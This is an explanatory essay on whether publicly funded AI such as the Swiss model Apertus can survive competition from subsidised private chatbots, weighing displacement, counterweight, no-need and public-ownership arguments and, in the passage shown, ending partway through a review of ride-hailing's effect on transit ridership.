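# Can public AI survive competition from subsidised private platforms?

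## What public AI is and what it would mean for it to survive

Public AI is artificial intelligence that governments or nonprofits fund, that the public may use, and that is accountable to a public body or a public mission. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that argues for such projects, traces the term to a 2023 essay by the technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. By 2025, governments in Europe, Asia and North America were funding computing centres, data collections and language models for public AI. Private companies offer much the same things, usually more capable and often free, and it is unclear whether the public versions can survive alongside them.

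The Swiss language model Apertus shows the difficulty. The Swiss AI Initiative, a group of public research institutions centred on the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025. On the same day, a nonprofit service called the Public AI Inference Utility offered it to anyone through a free chat window. Sanders and Schneier report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) that Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 92%. They place it roughly level with the model behind the first ChatGPT of 2022. Version 1.5 narrowed the gap in July 2026, but a Zurich agency that tested it told Swissinfo that it still trailed commercial models (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026).

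The commercial rival is also free. In August 2026 OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Two months later it gave them a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, and by then it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面*, 2026). ChatGPT generally gives better answers than the public service, but not always. Sanders and Schneier estimate, based on past comparisons of models with similar gaps in test scores, that people might prefer Apertus to GPT-5 about one time in three. The public service also has attractions that a knowledge test does not measure. By default it does not train on users' chats, and it has a plug-in for Swiss German.

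### What counts as public

Advocates and scholars define public AI differently. The Public AI Network sets three conditions: everyone can get access free or at cost, the public has ultimate control, and the funding is durable enough for others to build on the result. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, count any government effort to develop AI infrastructure but exclude regulation and open-source projects without government backing. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, include nonprofits. Aspen Digital quotes the loosest definition, from Joshua Tan, who leads product work at the Inference Utility: a system qualifies if it is publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provisioned "or governed by a public body".

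Which projects count as public AI depends on the definition. Apertus counts under the government-only definition, but the nonprofit chat service that provides access to it is doubtful. Even Apertus is doubtful under a strict test of public control, because its scientists have deliberately kept the project at a distance from Swiss political institutions, as Sanders and Schneier point out. Few projects meet every condition, which is a good reason to treat publicness as a matter of degree, as Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* does with its "gradient of publicness". This section's opening definition takes a middle course by including nonprofits but requiring public use and some form of public accountability.

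A public option is narrower than public AI. *The Public Options Tool Kit*, from the Roosevelt Institute, quotes the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, who define it as a government programme that provides an important service at reasonable cost and coexists with private providers of the same service. Public libraries, which coexist with bookshops, are an example. A government supercomputer that only university researchers may use counts as public AI under Sitaraman and Parek's definition, which does not require public use, but it is not a public option because most people cannot use it. For AI, the requirement that the government run the service has to be applied loosely, because nonprofits run several of the services that aim to be public options. These include the Inference Utility and Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that also runs on Apertus and that EPFL described in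 *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

Any layer of an AI system can be public. From bottom to top, the layers are computing power (chips and the data centres that house them), the data a model learns from, the model itself, and the service people use on a phone or at work. Computing power is needed for both training and inference. Training produces the model in a long and expensive burst, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests and continues for as long as people make them. A country may be well equipped for training but poorly equipped for inference. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says the Utility exists because national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock.

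Models also differ in how much their makers release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training, and run the model on their own machines. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. A fully open model such as Apertus also comes with its training code and information about its training data, so that others can inspect and reproduce it. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, the makers release none of this. Openness lets a model outlast its funding. If the Swiss money ran out, copies of Apertus would remain on thousands of machines, but the free chat service would stop as soon as nobody supplied the computing power.

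### Four approaches

Sitaraman and Parek studied programmes in nine countries and regions and found four approaches, which governments often combine.

In outsourced provision, the state obtains AI from private firms. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource offers researchers computing time, models and tools, mostly donated by companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. India's national programme gets discounted time on more than 18,000 AI chips, which the bidding companies continue to own. Outsourcing is the quickest approach, but it makes the state dependent on a few suppliers, and the civil service learns too little about the technology to write good contracts or regulate well.

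In networked collaboration, the state pays and a network of universities, institutes and nonprofits decides on the technology. New York State's Empire AI, a computing centre for the state's universities, works this way. Apertus, which appeared four months after the study, also fits the description. Such networks are good at training people and at research with no obvious route to profit, but they need large, long-term funding to compete with companies for staff and machines.

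In state-corporation fusion, the state or its rulers own or invest in the leading firms, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. This gives governments more direct influence over what the firms build, but outsiders find it hard to tell public benefit from private gain. The approach is hardly available to countries without such holdings.

The last approach is the public option, which government both funds and runs. The clearest example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a computing system open to public researchers and companies. Public options build the state's own skills and add a competitor to a concentrated market, but they require sustained spending and a government willing to employ the engineers.

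Cheap private rivals threaten some forms of public AI more than others. A government that buys from private firms saves money when their prices fall, while one that runs its own chat service may lose users. Outsourced programmes may therefore outlast the others quite easily, but only as public budgets for private products.

### How a private price can be subsidised

A price is subsidised when money from investors, or from a company's other businesses, holds it down, but not when it is low only because costs are low. Investors may cover years of losses because they expect growth to repay them. A company with large profits from advertising or from renting out cloud computing can fund an unprofitable chatbot for as long as it sees a reason to. Paying subscribers, investors and, more recently, advertisers all help fund free tiers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*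 (2026), OpenAI announced tests of advertising on its free tier and its $8-a-month tier, and said the aim was to let more people use the product with fewer limits or without paying.

All these arrangements look like the same price to the user and to a public competitor, but they differ in how long they can last. Investors eventually want a return. Advertising can fund a service indefinitely, and if it brings in enough, a service that is free to the user may not be running at a loss. Taxpayers or donors subsidise public services too. The Inference Utility's free chats depend on donated chip time, and Public AI names advertising as a second source of support.

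### Three measures of cost

Whether a price is "below cost" depends on the measure of cost. The narrowest measure counts only the small amount of electricity and chip time needed to serve one more request. A wider one counts all the computing behind the service, including chips that sit idle at night and free users' chats. The widest adds all other costs, including staff, marketing and the training of new models.

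Suppose a company sells 100 million answers a month at one cent each, which brings in $1 million. It spends $800,000 on computing for the service, another $300,000 on staff and marketing, and $900,000 on training the next model.

| Measure of cost | Cost per answer | Result at a price of 1 cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving one more request | 0.3 cents | gain of 0.7 cents |
| All computing for the service | 0.8 cents | gain of 0.2 cents |
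| Everything, including training | 2.0 cents | loss of 1.0 cent |

The company earns 0.2 cents on each answer after paying for computing, but investors still pay half its total costs because those earnings don't yet cover the $1.2 million a month it spends on staff, marketing and training. At the same price, it would break even at 600 million answers a month.

That assumes training costs stay constant, but they have risen fast. A LessWrong essay, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, illustrates the effect. If a company earns twice what it spends on inference, it can use half its computing to serve customers, and the revenue also covers the other half, which goes to research. But if it expects to need three times as much computing next year, and wants to spend as much on research now as it will then spend on serving customers, research alone would take one and a half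 times its current computing.

Whether real companies look profitable also depends on which costs are counted. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* judged that running models probably earned a decent margin, but that OpenAI's margin was close to zero after staff and marketing, before any research costs. The result also depends on the date. By the June quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating profit with training costs included (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

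The choice of measure affects what a public competitor should expect when the investors' money stops. The invented company could stop training new models, cut staff and marketing by a third, and keep selling answers from its existing model at one cent. A public service that hoped a price rise would win users back might never see one, although it could catch up much more easily with a rival that had stopped improving.

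### Four senses of survival

People who say that public AI will or will not survive may mean any of four things.

- It stays funded: somebody pays for the staff and the computing next year as well.
- It stays used: people or public offices actually rely on it.
- It stays good enough for its purpose, whatever that purpose is.
- It stays independent: the companies that it exists to balance cannot stop it, or dictate its terms, by withdrawing computing, models or money.

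Funding is the easiest to check, since budgets are usually public. Use is harder to check. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but someone who downloads a model may only try it briefly. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

The third sense has to be judged against a stated purpose, because the same model can be good enough for one job and not for another. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, many of them sensitive. The Zurich agency that tried it for answering citizens' questions had not thought it ready for client projects. Lavrovsky says Apertus was never designed to rival ChatGPT. That is a fair defence of a model that others are supposed to adapt, but a weaker defence of a public chat window, for which ChatGPT is the obvious comparison.

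A public AI service can depend on private companies to different degrees. The home page of Public AI lists Amazon Web Services and Intel as partners, alongside public computing centres in Germany and Australia. A service can survive losing one of several donors, but not its only supplier. It may also depend on private companies for its model. Singapore's SEA-LION project began by training its own small models and later moved mostly to adapting open-weight ones from Google and Alibaba. Nobody can take back weights that are already on a public server, but the project then relies on those companies for the next generation of models.

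A tax-funded service can pass the first test and fail the other three. A company that loses its customers soon loses its income and has to improve or close, but a tax-funded service can keep its income after its users leave. A ministry could go on paying for a chatbot that its own staff ignore in favour of a private one, that runs on a model several years old, and that sits in a data centre rented from one of the firms it was supposed to offset. Tax funding also means that a private rival cannot bankrupt the service by undercutting it. Legislators can still close it, though, and a service with few users has few people to defend it when they try.

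Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether private services take users away, whether their prices are below cost, and whether a public service needs many users to be worth having. A private chat service that covers its costs through advertising may draw away all the users of a public one without pricing below cost. A heavily subsidised private service may fail to attract an office that needs to keep its documents in the country. A public model with few users might still provide a government with staff who understand the technology and an alternative when a supplier's terms become unacceptable.

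Ride-hailing has a longer record that can be used to test some of this. Uber and Lyft, companies that match passengers with drivers through a phone app, spread in the 2010s with large sums of investors' money, in cities that already had tax-supported buses and trains. Researchers have had more than a decade to study whether the apps were a substitute that drew riders from public transit or a complement that brought it more, and the companies' fares and accounts cover the years both during and after their expansion. The comparison is imperfect because a bus costs nearly as much to run empty as full, so a transit agency that loses riders loses fare income but saves little, while a chat service that loses users also spends less on computing. People can also keep running an AI model they have downloaded after its public provider shuts it down, which riders can't do with a bus line.

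## The main answers and where they disagree

There are four main answers. The displacement answer is that private competition will push public AI out, and the ride-hailing record matters most to people who hold this view. The counterweight answer is that public AI can last because it serves a distinct purpose. The no-need answer is that nobody needs public AI, and the ownership answer is that governments should take shares in the private companies instead. Some people hold more than one of these views. For example, Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a public option, but they also want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them.

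### Displacement

The argument that private rivals will displace public AI runs in five steps.

1. A private company uses money from investors or from its other businesses to offer a very good service free or cheaply, and most people choose it.
2. The company learns from all those users and improves faster.
3. The public service has few users, so legislators struggle to justify its budget.
4. With less money the public service falls further behind, and loses more users.
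5. Once it has closed or stopped mattering, the company raises its prices or cuts back free access, and people have no public service to turn to.

Steps three and four reinforce each other, so a small early disadvantage could end in closure. The chain as a whole is a reconstruction, since various authors assert parts of it but none of those cited here connects them.

The first step has the most support. Particle's *Reliant and compliant*, an article on an Australian science site, reports that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it made in 2024 and calls such below-cost pricing "a trap". A company that can afford the losses gets customers to build its product into their work until switching costs too much. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, sees a similar purpose in OpenAI's advertising. He says the ads help cover the cost of free users, who are 90% or more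 of the total, and also let the company give them its newest and most expensive models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, describe how closed laboratories collect training data from programmers. The cheapest way to use a leading coding assistant heavily is the company's own subscription, which works only in the company's own software. Using the same model through an open-source program means paying the API price, which is several times higher. Most programmers therefore have good reason to subscribe, and the company's software then records their instructions, their corrections and the errors they hit. Tan and colleagues say closed laboratories gain "a compounding advantage" because they keep this valuable training material to themselves.

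Several people predict higher prices. Michigan Public (2026) quoted one who expected subscriptions to "go up sharply", as they did for streaming services, and another who thought everyone would have to pay once the free versions went away. Democracy at Work's July 2026 column on South Korea, *Everyone's AI*, says that only 1.8 million of the more than 34 million Korean users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude pay, and warns that one pricing change could cut off the rest. But these people expect prices to rise because users will depend on the product. None of them cites the closure of a public service as the cause, so that part of step five is reconstructed.

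Step three is entirely a reconstruction. The Korean column comes closest to it. The government there opened bidding in July 2026 for a free public chatbot, and under the tender, state support ends in 2030, after which the operators must find their own income. This threatens the service's funding, but officials set that end date before the service had any users to lose. Writers do say that public models trail private ones, as in step four, but they attribute the gap to small models, scarce engineers or slow procurement, not to a loss of users.

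The argument is also weak on why people choose the private service. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports a study in which closed models took about 80% of use although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance on release and soon caught up. The estimated saving from allocating users better was about $25 billion a year. If people pay six times as much for a slightly better or more familiar product, a low price can't be the main attraction. Price matters even less for chat services, because the public one is free as well. There the subsidy mainly pays for a better model than a free service could otherwise offer. If the subsidy ended and the price rose, some users would probably pay it rather than switch to the public service.

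The last step has a different problem, which is that a public service with hardly any users is not holding anyone's prices down, so its closure would not free a company to raise them. The number of alternatives customers have is what restrains prices. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe leading models as "basically commodities" and say that open-source and Chinese competitors, a few months behind, give away the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Prices could rise far above costs only if those competitors stopped giving models away too, which some might do. Tan and colleagues note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and they cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's Llama models. The displacement argument is therefore more convincing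 if it covers free and open AI in general, of which public AI is a small part.

A company's early investors may not need the price rise to make a profit. The legal scholars Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein use the term "venture predation" for cases in which these investors sell out at a profit before anyone knows whether the company will recoup its losses.

### Counterweight

The best-known advocates of public AI want it to put competitive pressure on private companies, not to win most of the users. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier (2024) argued that the United States needed a public option "not to replace corporate AI but to serve as a counterbalance". Federally funded models would set a baseline for price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or exceed to compete. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders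 and Schneier (2026) repeat the idea and compare it to a public option in health insurance. They concede that Apertus scores lower on tests than the leading commercial models, but say it is far ahead in transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright.

A second version of this answer starts from the government's own needs. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal worry about the state depending on a handful of companies. A sole supplier can charge more, demand concessions, or withhold a service because its owner disagrees with a policy. Their example is Elon Musk's control over the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. They want the government to own data centres and train models with its own employees, who would also be better at judging what contractors offer.

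Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public AI system would increase competition even if only public bodies could use it, because the government could do the work itself whenever the market's offers were poor. Companies bidding for contracts would know this and have to price accordingly. They also argue that the government needs its own advanced models to study safety, because private firms underinvest in it. If a dangerous system ever emerged, they would rather that accountable public employees encountered it first, in a closed facility.

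Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI is limited because a downloaded model does nothing until somebody supplies chips, engineers and a usable interface, which few people can do. They therefore want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them. Tan works at the Inference Utility, which the paper gives as an example of what it recommends, so he has an interest in the outcome. The paper is still unusually useful because it answers five opposing views one at a time.

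The paper responds to those who think the market already works by arguing that "access is not governance", because a company can withdraw a free model at any time. It gives much the same answer to those who point out that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. This is a good argument for storing copies of the best open models and owning enough computing power to run them in an emergency, but a weaker one for a public chat service that competes for users every day.

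Others expect open source to catch up on its own. On this point, Tan and colleagues cite January 2026 downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

| Model | Who trained it | Downloads a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3-7B | a nonprofit | 170,000 |
| CLAP, which links sound and language | LAION, a nonprofit using public supercomputers | 14 million |

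The company is far ahead in general-purpose language models. CLAP is the exception, and Tan and colleagues take it as evidence that public computing power can let nonprofits match companies. It may be better evidence that specialising works, because CLAP is a component that developers build into other software, in a field that attracts less corporate money than chatbots do. Download figures also include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they are a rough guide to how many people rely on a model.

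The paper has a sound reply to people who prefer regulation, which is that a law can forbid harmful conduct but can't ensure that a usable service exists. Its reply to the objection that governments are inefficient is weaker. Tan and colleagues list GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes, and Sitaraman and Pascal list the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid vaccines. These show that governments can do hard technical work, but none of them had to win the public over from a good private service that was already free. The better part of the reply is that governments already spend heavily on buying AI and could ask for more public benefit in return.

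The counterweight answer doesn't fully explain how a public service would put pressure on companies. A baseline constrains a company only if somebody acts on the comparison. The public service cannot undercut a free chatbot on price, and its supporters admit that it is behind on quality. That leaves ethics and openness, but most users would have to care about those enough to switch, and so far few seem to. Sitaraman and Pascal's version avoids this difficulty because the government is a large customer and can act on the comparison itself. But it works only if the government's engineers could plausibly do the job, and companies would soon learn if they couldn't.

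Supporters also disagree about how good the public model has to be. A 2025 white paper on public AI, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls for at least one fully open model with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary models. That is a much more expensive commitment than Schneier and Sanders's defence of Apertus implies.

Most of these authors explain why public AI deserves to last, but not whether it will. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that the long-term competitiveness of two public models, the Emirates' Falcon and the American AuroraGPT, "remains to be seen". In an earlier essay, *Build AI by the People, for the People*, Schneier and Sanders urged the United States to start public development soon, before AI became critical infrastructure. If timing matters that much, the displacement argument may be right about countries that start late.

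### No need, or obsolete on arrival

On 31 May 2026 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein proposed a public agenda for AI. According to a summary by Anthropic's Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), Klein wanted a publicly controlled model about as capable as the best private ones, subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed government purchases of AI that solves public problems, and new public datasets. His precedent was the Protein Data Bank, a store of protein structures that public money has supported since the 1970s and that later AI breakthroughs relied on.

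A week later Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in the Washington Examiner with *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He makes three objections. First, he argues that the government is too slow, so its AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He points to Healthcare.gov, whose launch failed despite years of preparation, and to the US tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to replace systems written in a nearly extinct programming language. Second, he argues that a government AI would cost too much, because the state would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against the richest companies in history while legislators fought over where to put the data centres. Third, whoever held power could shape its answers, for instance by deciding how much weight the model gave to the *Wall Street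 Journal* and how much to the *New York Times*. Nighohossian does not object to the government using AI, but thinks it should not build its own, just as it should not build its own mobile phone.

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputers, published a more technical attack in October 2024. *A critique of the call for public AI* goes through Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line. They had hoped for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood argues that no such people exist in AI. The government could train experts, but they would leave unless it offered competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supported its best performers. Lockwood also argues that most of the money would go on duplicating data centres and models that companies had already built, leaving little for applications that help the public.

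Lockwood also thinks a better arrangement already exists. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation fund national supercomputers that contractors build and operate, and much of the software underneath modern AI, such as PyTorch, is open for anyone to use and improve. Lockwood saw no basis for assuming that a few firms would end up in control, because competition was so fierce that people in the industry were working 60-hour weeks, and no AI company yet had a clear path to profit.

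Some opponents of the view that the market already supplies cheap AI make claims that support it. Schneier and Sanders say open competitors trail the leaders by only months and cost nothing. If so, most people already have an alternative to any one company. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer adds that every big change in communications technology brings calls for political control, always on similar grounds.

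Nighohossian's objection about obsolescence is strong against Klein's proposal, because a frontier model that falls behind has failed at its purpose. It is weaker against models with narrower jobs, such as the translation work for which Ticino chose Apertus. The objection also depends on the premise that only the best model is worth having. That is plausible for a scientist or a programmer, but many office tasks don't require the best model.

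Lockwood's case for partnership is partly a dispute about what "public" means. Most definitions in use would count a taxpayer-funded supercomputer for public research as public AI, even if a contractor runs it. Lockwood objects to a government owning every layer from chips to applications and employing all the engineers itself. That is a fair criticism of Sitaraman and Pascal, who asked for something close to this, but it doesn't apply to more modest projects.

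The two critics also assume that what the market offers now will stay on offer. Lockwood's remark about profits gives a reason to doubt this. If AI companies were losing money in 2024, investors were paying part of their customers' bills, and nobody could be sure what the price would be once they stopped. Anthropic's later operating profit makes this less worrying, at least for one company. Access is also a concern, because American firms that compete hard with one another can still all be subject to the same US export rule. That matters far more to users in South Korea than to users in the United States.

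The two sides disagree about whether a supplier would ever use its power over a government. Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product over a political difference, and argues that companies outlast presidents and would not risk the lasting damage. Lockwood rejects Starlink as an example because Musk was not an agent of the US government and had no duty to carry out its policy. That seems to concede Sitaraman and Pascal's concern, since they object to relying on a person with no such duty.

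Nighohossian's point about political influence is the hardest for supporters of public AI to dismiss, because it would still apply to a service with plenty of money and users. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the US government's record of spying on civil rights leaders, and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Keeping private services alongside the public one may be a better protection, because people who distrust the public service can leave. A government that controlled the main private services would remove that protection, so the objection is more serious for the ownership proposals.

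### Ownership

If people prefer private AI, a government could take a share of the companies they already use instead of building a rival model and trying to attract users to it. The government would then gain from the companies' success. Proposals range from small shareholdings to complete nationalisation.

Senator Bernie Sanders (not Schneier's co-author Nathan Sanders) has proposed the largest plan before the US Congress. His *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth and the control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in their own stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives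 the threshold for the tax as $200 million in annual sales.

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a seven-member commission that the president would nominate from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress and the Senate would confirm. The commission would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The office values the fund at about $7 trillion and estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000.

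Some of the intended targets accept the principle. Hajdari, in *Public ownership of AI?*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senator he supported public stakes but not at 50%, and that President Trump spoke warmly of making the American people "partners". The Trump administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, count deals with more than two dozen companies and say the Intel stake is worth five times what the government paid. They think the main issue is whether the public gets any say in how a few companies remake work and public discussion. They criticise the administration for acting with almost no public debate, but defend public shareholding as normal in Europe and Asia, where governments own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel.

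Governments can also take smaller stakes in companies in return for helping them. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* describes reports that India's government might take a small share of Sarvam AI, a leading Indian company, in exchange for public support that included computing power.

Sanders and Schneier think government shareholding would backfire. A government that owned half of the AI industry would profit from its growth, which would tempt it to relax regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competitors. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. In their account, the holdings have not made the companies greener, and the state's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. They would rather governments taxed AI companies to share the wealth and built public AI to influence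 the technology. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also warns in *An End to AI Competition?* that government seats on company boards would create perverse incentives.

Two months later Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalisation, which is mostly consistent with their earlier position. In June they objected to the state sharing an interest in profits with private investors, whereas in August they imagined companies that investors had given up on, with no profits to share. The government would then take over OpenAI and Anthropic and divide each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, under local or regional ownership and strict rules on fees. Executives and investors would not get generous payouts, and pay would fall to civil-service levels.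 Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants nationalisation even while the companies are thriving, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

Shareholding depends on the government using its votes for public ends even when these conflict with the value of its shares. Senator Sanders's bill makes that harder by tying a popular annual payment to the fund's value. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI companies might well punish a commission that slowed the companies down. With half of the votes, the commission could block decisions, but it would need support from other shareholders or directors to adopt anything new.

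A weakness of the nationalisation plan is that the government could lose the staff it takes on. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that a frontier model loses its value within months and that similar ones are available free. That makes the staff the lasting asset, but the plan would cut their pay and invite the dissatisfied to leave. If private laboratories were still hiring, the state might be left with data centres and outdated models. The plan works better if the whole industry has collapsed and the engineers have few other offers.

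Either way, only a few governments could apply this answer to the leading companies. The United States can tax or seize OpenAI, but Switzerland and South Korea can't. They can buy shares like any other investor, take stakes in smaller domestic firms, or build their own AI.

### The questions that divide them

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far to trust a government to run a chatbot, and evidence will not settle them. Five others are at least partly factual.

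| Question | Finding | Answer it would strengthen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did ride-hailing take riders from public transit? | It took many | Displacement |
| | It took few, or brought transit new riders | Counterweight |
| Were ride-hailing fares below cost, and did they rise? | They were, and later rose well above cost | Displacement |
| | Competition kept them close to cost | No need |
| Do companies sell AI below cost? | Prices don't cover even the computing | Displacement, and nationalisation if investors give up |
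| | Prices cover everything, including training | No need |
| Can a public service keep up? | It can stay close behind on a realistic budget | Counterweight |
| | The gap grows, or the cost is out of reach | No need, or ownership |
| How much use does leverage over companies require? | Use by public bodies is enough | Counterweight |
| | It takes a large share of ordinary users | Displacement, or ownership |

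The transit evidence can support only part of the displacement argument. If apps took riders from buses, that would show that a subsidised private service can draw people away from a public one, but not that legislators then cut the buses' funding. Nobody has argued for that second step in the case of AI. Evidence that agencies lost riders but kept their budgets would count against displacement, at least as a prediction about funding.

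Higher fares are also easy to misread. When investors stop subsidising a company, it has to charge more even if it faces strong competition, and the fare rises to about the cost of the ride. The displacement argument predicts a fare well above cost, because passengers have nowhere else to go. A public service would have more to offer passengers then, since it could charge less than the private company without a larger subsidy.

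AI prices may well lie between the two findings in the table, high enough to pay for the computing used to run the models but too low to pay for training them as well. That would weaken the prediction that cheap AI is about to disappear, but leave open whether private companies can afford to keep improving their models.

Whether a public service can keep up depends on how capable it needs to be. Klein and the Bertelsmann white paper call for public AI at or near the frontier, so by their standard a widening gap would be a failure. A steady lag of a year or two would badly weaken Klein's proposal but hardly affect Ticino's translations.

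How widely public AI must be used to give the government leverage over companies matters more than the other four points, because it determines how damaging a loss of users would be. Schneier argues that companies respond to a public baseline because they might lose customers to it, which requires a service that many people would consider using. Sitaraman and Pascal's argument requires only a government that can do its own work. The yardstick argument is that a public operator learns what AI costs to run, which helps officials judge the prices and terms that companies offer. If either of the last two arguments is right, public AI could lose nearly all of its ordinary users to ChatGPT and still be worth its budget, provided that it kept its engineers.

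## Whether ride-hailing took riders from public transit

Most studies find that ride-hailing took riders from American buses, and the better estimates put the loss at about a tenth of bus trips by 2018. Trains generally lost fewer riders, and may have lost none in the largest cities. One influential study, however, found that the average transit agency gained riders.

Uber can replace a bus or train trip, but it can also make transit more useful. A passenger may take the train most of the way and a car for the last mile, or go out by bus and come home by Uber late at night. Hall, Palsson and Price add in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (2018) that people who know they can get home quickly if a child falls ill may be more willing to commute by transit or live without a car. Surveys of passengers' habits don't show which effect is larger. In a 2016 Pew survey cited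 in the paper, 56% of weekly Uber users also took transit every week, compared with 9% of people who never used Uber. But people in city centres have more reason to use both, so they might have taken transit just as often without Uber.

Petrol became much cheaper and more people worked from home in the years when Uber was expanding, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate Uber's effect on transit. Most of the studies therefore use some version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cities with Uber to the change in similar cities without it. Suppose a city's transit system carries 100,000 passengers a day before Uber arrives and 96,000 a year later, while a similar city without Uber goes from 100,000 to 99,000. The first city lost 4% and the second lost 1%, so the estimated effect of Uber is a loss of three percentage points.

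That comparison is valid only if transit ridership in the first city would have changed as it did in the second had Uber stayed away. Uber reached different cities in different years, which gives researchers many such comparisons, but the results would be misleading if Uber had picked cities where transit was already failing. Hall and colleagues found that it mostly entered the largest cities first. Uber executives also told them that transit played no part in the formal process for choosing cities.

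### A gain for the average agency

Hall and colleagues used monthly ridership from 2004 to 2015 for nearly every American transit agency that receives federal money. Uber entered 196 of the metropolitan areas in their data. They measured its presence either by the date UberX, its standard cheap service, arrived or by how often people in the area searched Google for "Uber".

The estimate based on the arrival date alone was a 0.26% rise in ridership, which could easily be chance. But the effect grew with time, and after two years ridership was about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. The result was clearer with the Google measure, where ridership rose by 1.4% for each standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of an observation from the average) increase in searches.

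The averages conceal large differences between places.

| Group | Change in ridership after UberX arrived |
| --- | --- |
| Areas with fewer than 280,000 people | −5.9% |
| Areas with more than 280,000 people | +0.8% |
| Agencies with fewer than 82,000 trips a month | +6.0% |
| Agencies with more than 82,000 trips a month | −2.1% |

Small agencies in large metropolitan areas gained the most. Hall and colleagues speculate that there are two reasons. Many of these agencies are suburban bus systems with few routes and long waits, so Uber could fill more gaps in service. Transit passengers in large areas also tend to be richer, so more of them could afford an occasional Uber. The data don't show why anyone took a particular trip.

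### Losses on the buses

Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt of the University of Kentucky reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (2019). They found that each year after ride-hailing arrived, bus ridership fell by a further 1.7% and ridership on heavy rail, such as subways, by a further 1.3%.

Streetsblog's *Study: Uber and Lyft Caused U.S. Transit Decline* (2019) describes a study of 22 cities that found a slight gain for commuter rail. The study estimated that San Francisco's buses had lost 12.7% of their riders since 2010, and that the city would have to run 25% more bus service to make up for the loss. The average rate of 1.7% a year comes to about 12.7% over eight years, so the San Francisco figure looks like that average applied to the city rather than a separate measurement.

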